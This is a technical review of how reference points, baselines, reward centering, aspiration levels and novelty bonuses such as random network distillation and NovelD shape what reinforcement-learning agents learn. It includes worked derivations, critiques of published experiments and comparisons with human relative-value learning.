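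An agent that tracks only the external state can learn the wrong policy, even when the ranking of policies hasn't changed. Suppose a Q-learner keeps returning to the same junction. The left path gives a treat worth 1 on the first step and nothing on the second, while the right path gives nothing on the first and a treat worth 0.92 on the second. After discounting, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.91, so left is better. But if the agent habituates and can't observe its reference point, it learns to go right.

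On the left path, the treat raises the reference point in time to lower the reward on the second step, and the learner correctly counts that against going left. On the right path, the treat lowers the reward only after the agent is back at the junction. Q-learning scores the second step by adding the estimated value of the junction, which is the same whichever path the agent took, so the learner doesn't count the lower reward against going right. With these numbers, it prefers the right path whenever the later treat is worth more than 0.91, although it should do so only when the treat is worth at least 1.01.

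A learner that averages complete returns, without relying on its estimate for the next state, would choose correctly here, and a Q-learner that could observe the reference point would too. The error shrinks as habituation slows. At α = 0.001, the threshold is 1.009, which is almost the correct value.

### Baselines inside the learner

Many learning algorithms subtract a moving average from the agent's scores without changing what the agent is supposed to maximise. The average is part of the learning calculation, not the reward. In policy-gradient methods, this average is called a *baseline*.

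For a single decision, let π(a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a, and R(a) the score that follows. The learner adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction R(a)∇log π(a), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters. On average this is the direction that raises the expected score fastest. If the learner subtracts a baseline b that doesn't depend on the action, the average update changes by −E[b∇log π(a)], and

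E[b∇log π(a)] = b Σ π(a) · ∇π(a)/π(a)

= b ∇ Σ π(a)

= b ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others, and a bonus that every action shares doesn't change the average update. In longer tasks, the same proof works at each step, with R as the return after that step. The baseline there can vary with the state and with everything that happened before the action.

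Subtracting a baseline can still make learning much less noisy. Suppose two actions score 10 and 11, and the agent chooses each half the time. Without a baseline, choosing the better action raises the agent's preference for that action by 5.5, and choosing the worse one lowers the same preference by 5. The average change is a rise of 0.25, which is much smaller than the individual changes. With a baseline of 10.5, either choice raises the preference by exactly 0.25. Language-model training often uses the average score of several attempts at the same problem as a similar baseline.

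A baseline adjusts the learner's score for one decision and leaves the expected update unchanged. A reference point inside the reward works differently because the current action affects later reference points, and the agent has to take that into account. The incentive therefore shrinks to κ, and it can change direction if the designer weights losses differently from gains. The baseline and the reference point have the same effect if the agent maximizes only the immediate reward, because earlier outcomes have already fixed the current reference point.

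Gershman's proposal falls somewhere between the two. His agents maximise the discounted sum of their own prediction errors, so the reference point is whatever the agent expected. If the value estimates stay frozen while the agent adds up the errors, the sum telescopes to

value of the policy − estimated value of the starting state

The frozen estimate acts as the potential in potential-based shaping and leaves the ranking of policies for any one goal unchanged. Gershman also considers a mixture with weight w on value and 1 − w on prediction errors. Once the estimates are perfect, the mixture equals w times the ordinary value, so w shrinks value much as κ does.

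Gershman writes that an agent with perfect estimates will not try to reach states it already knows to be valuable. This seems right when the agent is choosing between goals, because every goal it has mastered scores zero. Once it has a goal, though, the best policy scores zero and anything worse scores below zero, so the agent still has a reason to pursue that goal.

### Reward centering

In *reward centering*, the learner subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new reward. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) update that average by moving it a small fraction of the way towards the latest reward. These two formulas are identical to those for habituation, but the method is meant to help an agent earn as much reward per step as possible in a task that never ends. The learner subtracts the average only to make the estimates easier to learn.

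Centering rewards helps because much of a value estimate is the same in every state. If a policy earns an average of r per step, each state's value contains the term r/(1 − γ), which doesn't affect the choice of actions. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the others give none. With γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so the learner has to detect differences of one or two between numbers close to a hundred. After centering, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

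Naik and colleagues tested reward centering with Q-learning on a queueing problem, in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a limited number of servers. Standard Q-learning performed worse as the discount factor γ approached 1, but the centered version did not, and it matched or beat the standard method at every discount factor they tried. At γ = 0.999, the learned values were about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. They also added constants between −8 and 8 to every reward, which doesn't change how policies rank in an unending task. The standard learner's behavior varied greatly with the constant, while the centered learner did about equally well with all of them.

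If the estimate of the average reward is off by a fixed amount k, every value shifts by k/(1 − γ) and the order of the actions stays the same. This matters in *off-policy* learning, where the agent acts by one policy while estimating the value of another, because a simple running average then reflects the policy the agent acts by. In a test with seven states, this estimate settled at about 0.5 when the correct figure was 0.25. Naik and colleagues instead updated the average from the prediction error rather than directly from the reward, which brought it much closer to the correct value.

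Centering doesn't work for tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent in a grid that receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centering makes every reward zero and leaves the agent no reason to reach the goal. They regard the baseline in policy-gradient methods as the nearest equivalent for such tasks, but not a very close one, because a baseline can vary from state to state.

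The benefits seem to extend to larger learners, but the gains are more modest. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with neural-network agents on simulated robots and Atari games. In one comparison on the robots, reward per step improved by an average of 10.76%. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) builds on centering to train groups of simulated vehicles to drive cooperatively.

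### Learners that adjust their own aspirations

Economists have also studied simpler learners that keep no value estimates and instead repeat actions that turn out better than an aspiration level and avoid actions that turn out worse. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, Börgers and Sarin (2000) let the aspiration level move towards the payoffs the learner has been getting. They find that this can improve long-run performance, because it stops even the best available action from falling short of the aspiration level. But it also leads to lasting departures from the best policy.

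The benefit of an adaptive aspiration level is clearest when each action always gives the same reward. Suppose action A gives 0.7 and action B gives 0.3. If the level is fixed at 1, both rewards fall below it and the learner keeps switching between the actions. If the level is fixed at 0.2, both rewards exceed it, and the learner can settle on B. If the level adapts and the learner mostly chooses A, the level moves to about 0.7, so A's reward no longer falls short and the learner stays with A.

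This fails when payoffs are random. Suppose action A yields 1 with probability 0.7 and action B yields 1 with probability 0.3, and both otherwise yield nothing. When a payoff exceeds the aspiration level, a typical learner of this kind raises its probability of choosing that action part of the way to 1. When a payoff falls below the aspiration level, the learner reduces that probability by some fraction. Both changes are proportional to the distance between the payoff and the aspiration level.

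A learner that always chose A would come to expect a payoff of 0.7. Three times in ten it would get nothing, and each failure would push it towards B. Successes couldn't raise its probability of choosing A above 1, so always choosing A is not stable. Averaging the pushes in each direction shows that the learner settles at choosing A about 68% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for always choosing A.

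Börgers and Sarin call this kind of effect *probability matching*, because the learner chooses each action about as often as that action is the best one. In this example, with the aspiration level fixed at 0.5, both frequencies are exactly 70%. Rivas (2011) shows that reinforcement learning can lead to probability matching more generally. He also proves that no rule in a broad class he calls quasi-linear is optimal in every environment where the learner also sees the rewards the other actions would have given.

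This happens because, after a failure, the aspiration learner cuts its probability of choosing A most when it is most committed to A. A policy-gradient learner that is nearly certain of A barely changes after one bad result, because its update shrinks with the remaining probability of B. It could use the same aspiration level as a baseline and still move towards A on average, so subtracting a moving average doesn't cause this by itself.

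The choice of standard also matters. In *Case Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler move the aspiration level towards the best average performance of any action so far, which they treat as a realistic guide to how well the learner could do. If a learner that has slipped into always choosing B compared payoffs with its own recent average, 0.3 would meet its standard. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the standard would stay near 0.7 and B would keep falling short, provided the learner had tried A often enough to know what A pays.

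## Learning agents rewarded by comparison and by expectation

Agents that keep value estimates can also benefit from an aspiration level. In one simulation by Dubey and colleagues, Q-learners rewarded for beating a fixed aspiration level collected more than three times as much food as Q-learners rewarded for the food itself. Most of the benefit seems to come from better exploration. Dubey and colleagues also rewarded agents for beating their own expectations. This helped in some worlds, but it makes an agent much more short-sighted than its designer intended.

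### The reward and the agents

The designer cares about the *objective reward* r, which here is food. The agent learns from a *subjective reward* with three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Q is the agent's current estimate for the state and action just tried, and ρ is an aspiration level set by the designer. The three weights lie between 0 and 1. The second part is a form of habituation, because Q rises as the agent gets used to eating. With w₁ = 0, w₂ = w₃ = 1 and ρ = 0.95, the first meal gives a reward of 1.05. Once the agent has fully learned to expect food, a meal gives a reward of about 0.01.

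All the agents used γ = 0.99 and kept a table of estimates that started at zero. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with a range of aspiration levels, learning rates and exploration rates. They scored each combination by the objective reward an agent collected over its lifetime, averaged over 100 versions of a world, and reported the best agent of each type.

The worlds were grids with walls, food worth 1, poison worth −1 and sinkholes that were hard to leave. One move in ten did not go where the agent chose. In the smaller grid, the food was about 12 steps from the start. In some worlds the agent could stay with the food, and in others eating moved it to a random square.

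| World | Objective only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, agent can stay with the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7×7, random restart after each meal (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7×7, food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13×13, random restart after each meal (12,500 steps) | low | low | 103 | 130 |

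Comparison accounts for most of the gains. Expectation adds nothing in the first two worlds, a little when the food moves, and more in the large grid, where food is hard to find.

### Why comparison makes an agent explore

Dubey and colleagues explain the result with a row of four states, where the agent starts at the left end and the food is at the right. With ρ = 0.95, a comparison-only agent gets −0.95 for every step without food, so its value estimate for the action it just took falls below zero. It then prefers untried actions, whose estimates are still zero. This keeps it moving to new states until it reaches the food, where it gets 0.05 per step and stays. An objective-only agent gets 0 everywhere except at the food, so until it finds the food, all its estimates are equal and it moves back and forth at random.

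A fixed aspiration level lowers every reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. It only changes how actions the agent has tried compare with those it hasn't.

A designer can also encourage exploration by *optimistic initialisation*, starting the agent with high estimates that experience then lowers. Dubey and colleagues tested this and concluded that comparison could not be reduced to it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their update rule when the aspiration level, ρ, is fixed. Subtracting ρ at every step is potential-based shaping with a constant potential of ρ/(1 − γ), which by Wiewiora's theorem is equivalent to raising the initial estimates by that amount. With ρ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, a comparison-only agent should therefore behave exactly like an objective-only agent whose estimates start at 95, just below the 100 that a permanent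 supply of food is worth. Other starting values would produce different behaviour, which may explain the disagreement.

### Leaving a place that no longer pays

In a second version of the four-state world, the food moved to the other end after 50 steps. The comparison-only agent and the agent with both components found it quickly, but the objective-only agent had not found it by step 100. Dubey and colleagues point to two differences between the agents. The estimated value of staying with the food converges to 100 for the objective-only agent, 5 for the comparison-only agent and 1.04 for the agent with both components. When the food disappears, the objective-only agent receives a reward of 0, while the other two receive −0.95 and −1.99, respectively.

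The comparison-only agent tries other actions sooner because it has much less to unlearn, so the size of the penalty is a slightly misleading explanation. Suppose the estimates have converged and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first step without food, the objective-only agent's estimate of the value of staying falls from 100 to 99.9, and the comparison-only agent's falls from 5 to 4.9. The estimates keep falling at about the same rate, and after 52 steps both have lost about 5. The comparison-only agent then values staying no more than an action it has never tried, while the objective-only agent still values staying at 95, far above its untried actions.

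The agent with both components does unlearn faster. By the same calculation, its estimate drops below zero after only 7 steps.

### How expectations shorten the horizon

Dubey and colleagues say that they did not study in detail how expectations interact with discounting. The following derivation is not from their paper, but it uses only their update rule. Write w for the weight on expectation and R for the parts of the subjective reward that don't contain Q. The update is

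Q ← Q + α[R + γ · max Q(next) − (1 + w)Q]

Learning settles when the expression in brackets averages zero, which gives

Q = R/(1 + w) + [γ/(1 + w)] · max Q(next)

This is the equation for an ordinary Q-learner with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w). The agent also scales every reward R down by the same factor, which doesn't affect its choices.

The published figures allow a check. An agent with w₂ = w₃ = 1 and ρ = 0.95 has R = 2 − 0.95 = 1.05 at the food. If it stays there, its estimate should settle at 1.05/(2 − 0.99) = 1.04, as Dubey and colleagues report. (These weights are inferred from the rewards they give for that agent.)

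Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait two steps for a reward of 2. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.96, so an ordinary agent waits. With w = 1, the effective discount factor is 0.495 and the later reward is worth only 0.49, so the agent takes the immediate reward.

| Weight on expectation (w) | Effective discount factor | Smallest reward worth waiting two steps for, instead of 1 now |
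|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 2.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 3.68 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 4.08 |

The reversal happens because the agent is penalised for expecting a reward that has not yet arrived. Suppose w₁ = w₂ = 1 and there is no comparison. On the first step towards the larger reward, the agent expects 0.49 and receives nothing, which gives a subjective reward of −0.49. On the second step it expects 0.99 and again receives nothing, which gives −0.99. The final step gives 2 for the reward and nothing for surprise, since the agent expected it. Discounted at 0.99, the three subjective rewards add up to 0.49, whereas taking the immediate reward of 1 gives a subjective reward of 1. Once the expectations have settled, the impatient policy is therefore the best one under the subjective reward.

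Linear habituation doesn't cause this reversal, because its reference point follows past outcomes and shrinks every incentive by the same factor κ. Dubey and colleagues' expectation includes rewards the agent has yet to receive, but they compare it only with the reward it has just received. Gershman uses the full prediction error, r + γ · max Q(next) − Q, which also credits the agent for having moved closer to a reward. Replacing r − Q with this error would multiply both γ · max Q(next) and Q by 1 + w in the update, so the effective discount factor would stay at γ. The impatience therefore comes entirely from the missing γ · max Q(next) term, which Dubey and colleagues left out deliberately to model short-sighted expectations.

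### Aspirations that are too high

In a simplified large grid, each meal returned the agent to its starting square. The comparison-only agent visited the squares around the food more often than the food itself. From the square immediately left of the food, its learned route to the food took three steps instead of one. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the agent had developed an aversion to the food. Every meal sent it back to the starting square, which it had visited many times without eating and whose estimated value had fallen with each visit.

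Setting the aspiration level to 0.6, three times the best value, reproduced the effect in the four-state world. The agent had learned the right policy by step 20, was acting wrongly in two states by step 60, and had recovered by step 100. This seems to be a failure of learning, since a fixed deduction per step leaves the shortest route to the food optimal. The food is three moves from the start, so no policy can average a reward of more than 1/3 per step. With an aspiration level of 0.6, every estimate must fall a long way, and the estimates for good actions can temporarily fall below those for bad ones.

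Adding expectation prevented the aversion. A comparison-only agent with w₃ = 1 and ρ = 0.6 that stayed in a place without food would eventually value it at −60. Adding expectation with w₂ = 1 would make that value −0.59, partly because the agent would look only a step or two ahead. In the simplified grid, agents with both components scored 145, compared with 132 for comparison alone.

Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped. Dubey and colleagues write that this did better than adding expectation, but they report the same mean (145.15) and standard deviation (11.13) for both, so one pair of figures is probably a mistake.

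Low aspirations cause the opposite problem. At ρ = −0.1, an agent gets a positive reward for finding nothing, and it will probably never discover the food. In the two 7×7 worlds with fixed food, the best aspiration levels were close to what the agents earned per step. When agents could stay with the food, the best level was 0.9 and they averaged 0.84. When they restarted after each meal, the best level was 0.05 and they averaged 0.06. To choose a good level, the designer may therefore need to know before training roughly how well the agent will do.

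### Near-equal options

Dubey and colleagues also tested aspiration levels on *multi-armed bandits*, tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options (arms) whose average rewards it doesn't know. The agent made 5,000 choices among ten arms. The best arm had an average reward of 1, and rewards had a standard deviation of 1.

When the other arms averaged between −1 and 0.9, a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 raised the score from 4,384 to 4,649, and one that rose in stages from 2 to 3.5 raised it to 4,796. The comparison agents did best with no random exploration, whereas the objective-only agent needed to choose at random a tenth of the time. Even if that agent had picked the best arm on every other choice from the start, its random choices would have limited its average score to about 4,530. Part of its disadvantage therefore came from exploring at random for its whole life.

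When the other arms all averaged between 0.87 and 0.97, the three kinds of agent scored almost the same (4,792, 4,786 and 4,791) and chose the best arm about equally often. But the comparison agents received a subjective reward of about −2.5 per choice, because every arm fell far short of their aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a simple measure of happiness and conclude that these agents were constantly dissatisfied without choosing any better.

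That conclusion depends on their measure. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) instead defines happiness as the prediction error, partly because adding a constant to every reward would otherwise make an agent happier or unhappier for no good reason. By that definition, once an agent has learned to expect −2.5, receiving it no longer counts as a disappointment, and the agent's average happiness is zero.

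Rising aspirations helped most when the payoffs drifted. An agent whose aspiration level rose by 0.005 at every step scored 34,609, compared with 32,220 for the objective-only agent and 30,880 for the best fixed level. Judging by the update rule, this is probably because a higher level lowers the estimate only for the arm the agent has just chosen. Neglected arms keep their older, higher estimates, so the agent eventually tries them again. Its subjective rewards fell throughout, even though it collected more objective reward than the others.

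### How much the simulations establish

The simulations show that these subjective rewards can train agents well, but not that comparison or expectation is the best way to train them. The objective-only agents in the grids had no exploration bonus and relied on occasional random moves, which makes them easy to beat when food is hard to find. Dubey and colleagues also tested UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has tried less often. In the bandits with fixed and clearly different arms, UCB scored 4,876, more than any comparison agent. It fell behind them when the payoffs changed abruptly, but it isn't designed for that.

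The grid search also left the discount factor fixed, so an agent could shorten its horizon only by subtracting expectations. In the world with moving food, the best expectation-only agent had w₂ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.9. It makes the same updates as an objective-only agent with a discount factor of 0.52, a learning rate of 1.71 and smaller rewards. A learning rate above 1 is unusual because each update overshoots its target, but a designer could set both numbers directly. The expectation-only agent's advantage over the objective-only agent (1,483 against 840) therefore doesn't show that subtracting expectations does anything an ordinary Q-learner can't do.

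The worlds were also a poor test of how much a short horizon hurts performance. They had only one kind of food, so the quickest safe route was best at almost any discount factor, and no agent had to pass up a small meal to get a larger one later.

Tuning probably inflates the scores of the more complicated agents somewhat, because Dubey and colleagues chose and scored the reward functions on the same 100 environments, and an agent with more components has more settings to choose from. When the food moved, adding expectation to comparison raised the mean score by 177, but the standard deviations across environments were 540 and 588. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the difference is only about 2.2 standard errors. The advantage of comparison over objective reward in the same world is far too large for tuning to explain.

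Dubey and colleagues have published their code, so others can check these points. It is less clear whether the results carry over to neural networks, because a network that lowers its estimate for one state usually changes its estimates for similar states, including ones the agent has never visited. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes a related deep-learning method, RS², which also uses an aspiration level, but to control exploration rather than to change the reward. The agent compares its expected return with the level and adjusts how widely it explores. The method puts reaching the level ahead of maximising return, which suits tasks such as keeping stock above a threshold. The paper doesn't test Dubey and colleagues' reward.

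### People who learn relative values

People also learn to value outcomes by comparison, and experiments show that this can lead them to choose worse when their options change. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people choose repeatedly between abstract symbols in four fixed pairs. People could win €1 in one pair and 10 cents in another, and could lose the same amounts in the other two. One symbol in each pair gave the better outcome 75% of the time, and the other 25%. Afterwards, people chose between symbols from different pairs, without being told the results.

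In this second phase, people often preferred symbols that were worth less. Across all its new pairings, they chose a symbol with a 75% chance of 10 cents, worth 7.5 cents on average, 71% of the time. They chose a symbol with a 25% chance of €1, worth 25 cents on average, only 41% of the time. They had apparently learned that the first was the good one in its original pair and the second the bad one. They also preferred the first when the two were paired directly.

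Bavard and colleagues explain this by *range adaptation*, in which people rescale outcomes to the range available in each context. In the fully relative version of their model, the better outcome in any pair counts as 1 and the worse one as 0, whether the stakes are €1 or 10 cents and whether people stand to win or lose money. A mixture of relative and absolute values fitted people's choices best, with relative values given an average weight of about one half.

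A smaller weight on relative value would be enough to reverse the preference. The 10-cent symbol is worth 0.75 in relative terms and 0.075 euros, while the other symbol is worth 0.25 on both scales. A weighted average of the two scales is therefore higher for the 10-cent symbol when relative value has a weight above about 26%.

Rescaling helps during learning by making small differences easier to notice. People with a higher relative weight chose better in the 10-cent pairs and worse in the second phase. Bavard and colleagues estimated the weights from people's choices, so some correlation is expected, but the pattern does illustrate the trade-off. LNC2, the Paris laboratory behind this research, suggests that rescaling is beneficial overall because the brain can't know what its next task will be.

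The tendency was stronger in the experiment that sometimes also showed what the other symbol would have paid, and in people who understood that the pairs were fixed. It also grew as people learned. Bavard and colleagues argue that slow, passive habituation can't explain it, because the pairs came up in mixed order and no context lasted long enough. Each context seems to have its own reference point, whereas Dubey and colleagues' aspiration level is the same everywhere. Lowering both values in a pair by the same amount doesn't affect a choice within that pair, but if the amount differs between pairs, it can easily reverse a choice between symbols from different pairs.

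A much larger experiment by Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) found the same reversal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed its data from 800 people. In the critical choice, people could take either a 25% chance of 10 points or a 75% chance of 1 point. They picked the first only 42% of the time, even though it is worth more than three times as much on average.

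Molinaro and Collins doubt that people rescale outcomes at all. They propose that people get an additional, internal reward for reaching their goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option available. The two accounts differ when there are three options. If the options pay about 14, 50 and 86 points, range adaptation places the middle one halfway up the scale, whereas an all-or-nothing goal reward gives it nothing, like the worst one. Their model fitted people's choices better than range adaptation in a preregistered experiment of this kind and in a replication. But in the data from 800 people, it was the best model for only about a third of them.

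Other papers examine the form of the rescaling or look for different causes. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* varied the number of options and the range of payoffs. It found evidence for range adaptation and against the main alternative, in which people divide each value by a quantity that depends on the other options. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* argues that repetition biases choices in such tasks, so people may favour a symbol partly because they have chosen it so often. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) notes that trial order and task framing also affect the human bias.

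Language models can show the bias even when no designer has built a reference point into their reward. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted a human bandit task in which options appear first in fixed pairs and then in new combinations. It found that the models of that time also carried relative values over to choices where they no longer applied.

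## Rewards that fade with familiarity: novelty, learning progress and surprise

Many working systems give the agent a bonus for encountering something new, and the bonus shrinks as that thing becomes familiar. Unlike a moving reference point, a novelty bonus brings no negative reward when the new thing goes away, so the earlier result that linear habituation shrinks every incentive equally doesn't apply. A novelty bonus is meant to change what the agent does, ideally only while the agent is still learning, which requires the bonus to fade.

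### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is 1/√n for the nth visit to a state. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The designer usually multiplies this bonus by a small weight and adds it to the task reward.

Each repeat visit to a state yields a smaller reward, but the total keeps growing. Without discounting, 10,000 visits to one state yield a total of about 200, while 2,500 visits to each of four states yield about 400. Spreading the same number of visits evenly over K states multiplies the total by roughly √K, so the agent does best by visiting all states equally often.

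Like the rats that worked for a new light after tiring of an old one, this agent habituates to particular stimuli. Its counts never go down, though, so returning to a state after a long absence earns no more reward than before. Some designers reset the counts at the start of each episode, which makes the agent more like the rats that slowed down within each session and pressed quickly again the next day.

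Counting visits is little use when states are images, because hardly any image appears twice. *Pseudo-counts* are instead calculated from a model that estimates how probable each image is, using how much the estimate changes after the model is trained on that image. An image the agent has never encountered can therefore have a positive count if it resembles familiar ones.

### Random network distillation

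Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure familiarity without counting anything. Their method, RND, works as follows.

1. The designer creates a neural network with random weights, the *target*, and never trains it. It turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. A second network, the *predictor*, receives the same image and tries to produce the same numbers.
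3. The agent's bonus is the squared difference between the two lists.
4. The predictor trains on the images the agent has met, so the difference shrinks for those images and for similar ones.

Burda and colleagues also divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary. This estimate falls as the errors fall, so the bonus presumably fades more slowly than the raw error.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, agents that received only the RND bonus, and never the game score, consistently found more than half the rooms. The best agent with both rewards often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Habituation changed how the bonus-only agents behaved. They scored best while picking up and using objects, but their scores did not stay high because they had no reason to continue once those interactions had become repetitive.

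The novelty bonus can also fade for states the agent has barely seen. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the signal disappears over time because the predictor generalises, and lists this as a serious drawback. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) reports that RND gives low novelty scores to regions the data cover poorly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistent bonuses by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution.

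### The noisy television

Before RND, a common bonus was the agent's error in predicting what it would see next. This bonus fades for anything the agent can learn to predict, but some things stay unpredictable. Suppose the agent predicts tosses of a fair coin, with the outcomes coded as 0 and 1. Its best guess is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however long it watches. Television static is also unpredictable, so an agent with this bonus can end up watching it because everything else has become familiar. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*.

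Burda and others tried this in an earlier paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. By Metoyer's account, they gave curious agents a noisy television and an action to change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the task reward.

In principle, RND removes the problem because the target's output depends only on the image in front of the agent, so the predictor doesn't have to predict what comes next. With a coin flip, the predictor soon learns to match the target's output for both faces, and the bonus fades. Static is harder because the exact pattern never repeats, so the bonus fades only as far as the predictor generalises from one pattern to another.

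Even a bonus that fades can favour pointless variety. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out the best policies exactly, without training any agents. In its example, a machine has an alarm that will ring either once or never, and a display that shows random digits and colours with known odds. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so turns off the display for good. The agent can learn nothing from the display, yet over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every best policy under the paper's count bonus skips the inspection. The agent earns more from several labels that keep appearing than from one that appears nearly every time, for the same reason that it earns more by visiting several states.

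Rewarding surprise, measured by how improbable the agent thought each observation was, gives the same result at every discount factor between 0 and 1. A fair coin flip sets the display's colour each time, so seeing it always yields one bit of surprise.

### Paying for learning instead of error

*Learning progress* rewards a fall in prediction error, measured here from one visit to the next. Suppose a toy gives a prediction error of 1/n on the nth visit, and a coin always gives 0.25.

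| Visit | Count bonus | Error, toy | Error, coin | Progress, toy | Progress, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0 |

After the fourth visit, an agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the coin to the toy. An agent rewarded for learning progress never gets any reward from the coin, and its reward from the toy fades much faster than it does for an agent whose reward depends on visit counts.

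Learning progress is the change version of a reward for accuracy, not of the prediction-error bonus, because it rewards falling error while the bonus rewards high error. Where the designer measures the error also matters. If the reward compared the error at the agent's current location with the error at its last one, it would reward the agent for turning from the television to a blank wall, without learning anything. *Compression progress*, a relative of learning progress, avoids this by testing the old and the updated model on the same data.

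Burda and colleagues knew that such measures deal with the noisy television, but set them aside because they take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. Gershman mentions another difficulty, that errors in predicting raw images are very noisy.

Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs can lead it to learn less, depending on how change is measured. Viteri and colleagues let an agent choose between learning four hidden yes-or-no facts at once and learning only three of them, one at a time. All 16 combinations of answers are equally likely. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, their formula gives 1.875 for learning all four facts and 3 for learning three in sequence, so the agent chooses the three. If the reward is information gained, the values are 4 bits and 3 bits, so it chooses all four. Expected information gain adds up to the total uncertainty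 removed, regardless of the number of steps. Absolute change counts every movement along the way, so it rewards the agent for reaching a conclusion in small steps.

### NovelD and the edge of the familiar

NovelD applies differencing to novelty itself. It compares two successive states and pays for the rise in novelty between them. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) gives the formula as

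reward = max(N(now) − αN(before), 0), on the first visit in an episode only

where N is usually the RND error and α is a weight. Suppose familiar states have a novelty of 0.1 and new ones have a novelty of 1.

| Step | Novelty itself | NovelD, α = 0.5 | Pure rise, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to familiar | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Familiar to new | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| New to new | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New to familiar | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

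NovelD concentrates the reward at the border of what the agent knows. With a weight of α = 1, an agent past that border would get nothing for going further into equally new territory, which may be why designers use a smaller weight. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) kept α = 0.5 from earlier work because it did well in preliminary experiments, and tried no other values.

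The formula ignores falls in novelty, the same flaw that sent the bicycle round in circles. Without the first-visit condition, an agent could step back and forth across the border and collect a reward on each crossing. That condition requires an explicit count of visited states, and *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this limits NovelD to discrete states.

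The NovelD paper reports that the method beat RND on a variety of tasks, including grid worlds and Atari games. We can't tell from this comparison whether differencing was responsible, because NovelD also adds the first-visit condition.

### A controlled comparison

Metoyer compared rewarding novelty with rewarding the relief of a need for novelty, using the same learner and 20 runs per condition. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. One group received an episodic count bonus of 0.001/√n the nth time they saw a view in an episode. The other groups had an "explore" need that grew at every step and fell whenever they saw a new view. They were rewarded for reducing a drive equal to the square of that need. Metoyer matched the sizes of the rewards based on what a random policy would earn.

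| Reward for exploring | Solved, training grid | Success over training, training grid | Success over training, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic count bonus | 17 of 20 | 0.702 | 0.579 |
| Need relief, slow growth | 11 of 20 | 0.387 | 0.328 |
| Need relief, fast growth | 0 of 20 | 0.060 | 0.011 |

The last two columns show the agents' success rate averaged over 25 tests during training. In a later round of experiments, agents with no exploration reward also solved the training grid in 11 of 20 runs, so the slowly growing need may not have helped.

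Satiation probably explains part of the gap. The need starts at 0.5 and each new view lowers it by 0.1, so if we ignore growth, five new views use it up. They bring rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 before weighting, and the sixth brings none, however unusual it is. The count bonus rewards every new view in full. The comparison is therefore evidence against this capped change reward, not against rewarding change in general.

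### Does the bonus distort the final policy?

If a bonus fades to zero, only the task reward remains, so the best policy is the one the designer wanted. But training may stop before the bonus fades, and bonuses that restart in every episode or reward unpredictable inputs never fade.

A small enough bonus may do no harm even if it lasts. In Metoyer's test, a new view added at most 0.001 to the reward. For an agent about to reach the goal, one step of delay lowers the return by about 0.011, mostly through discounting, so looking around first would reduce its total return. A bonus twenty times as large would have made looking around worthwhile.

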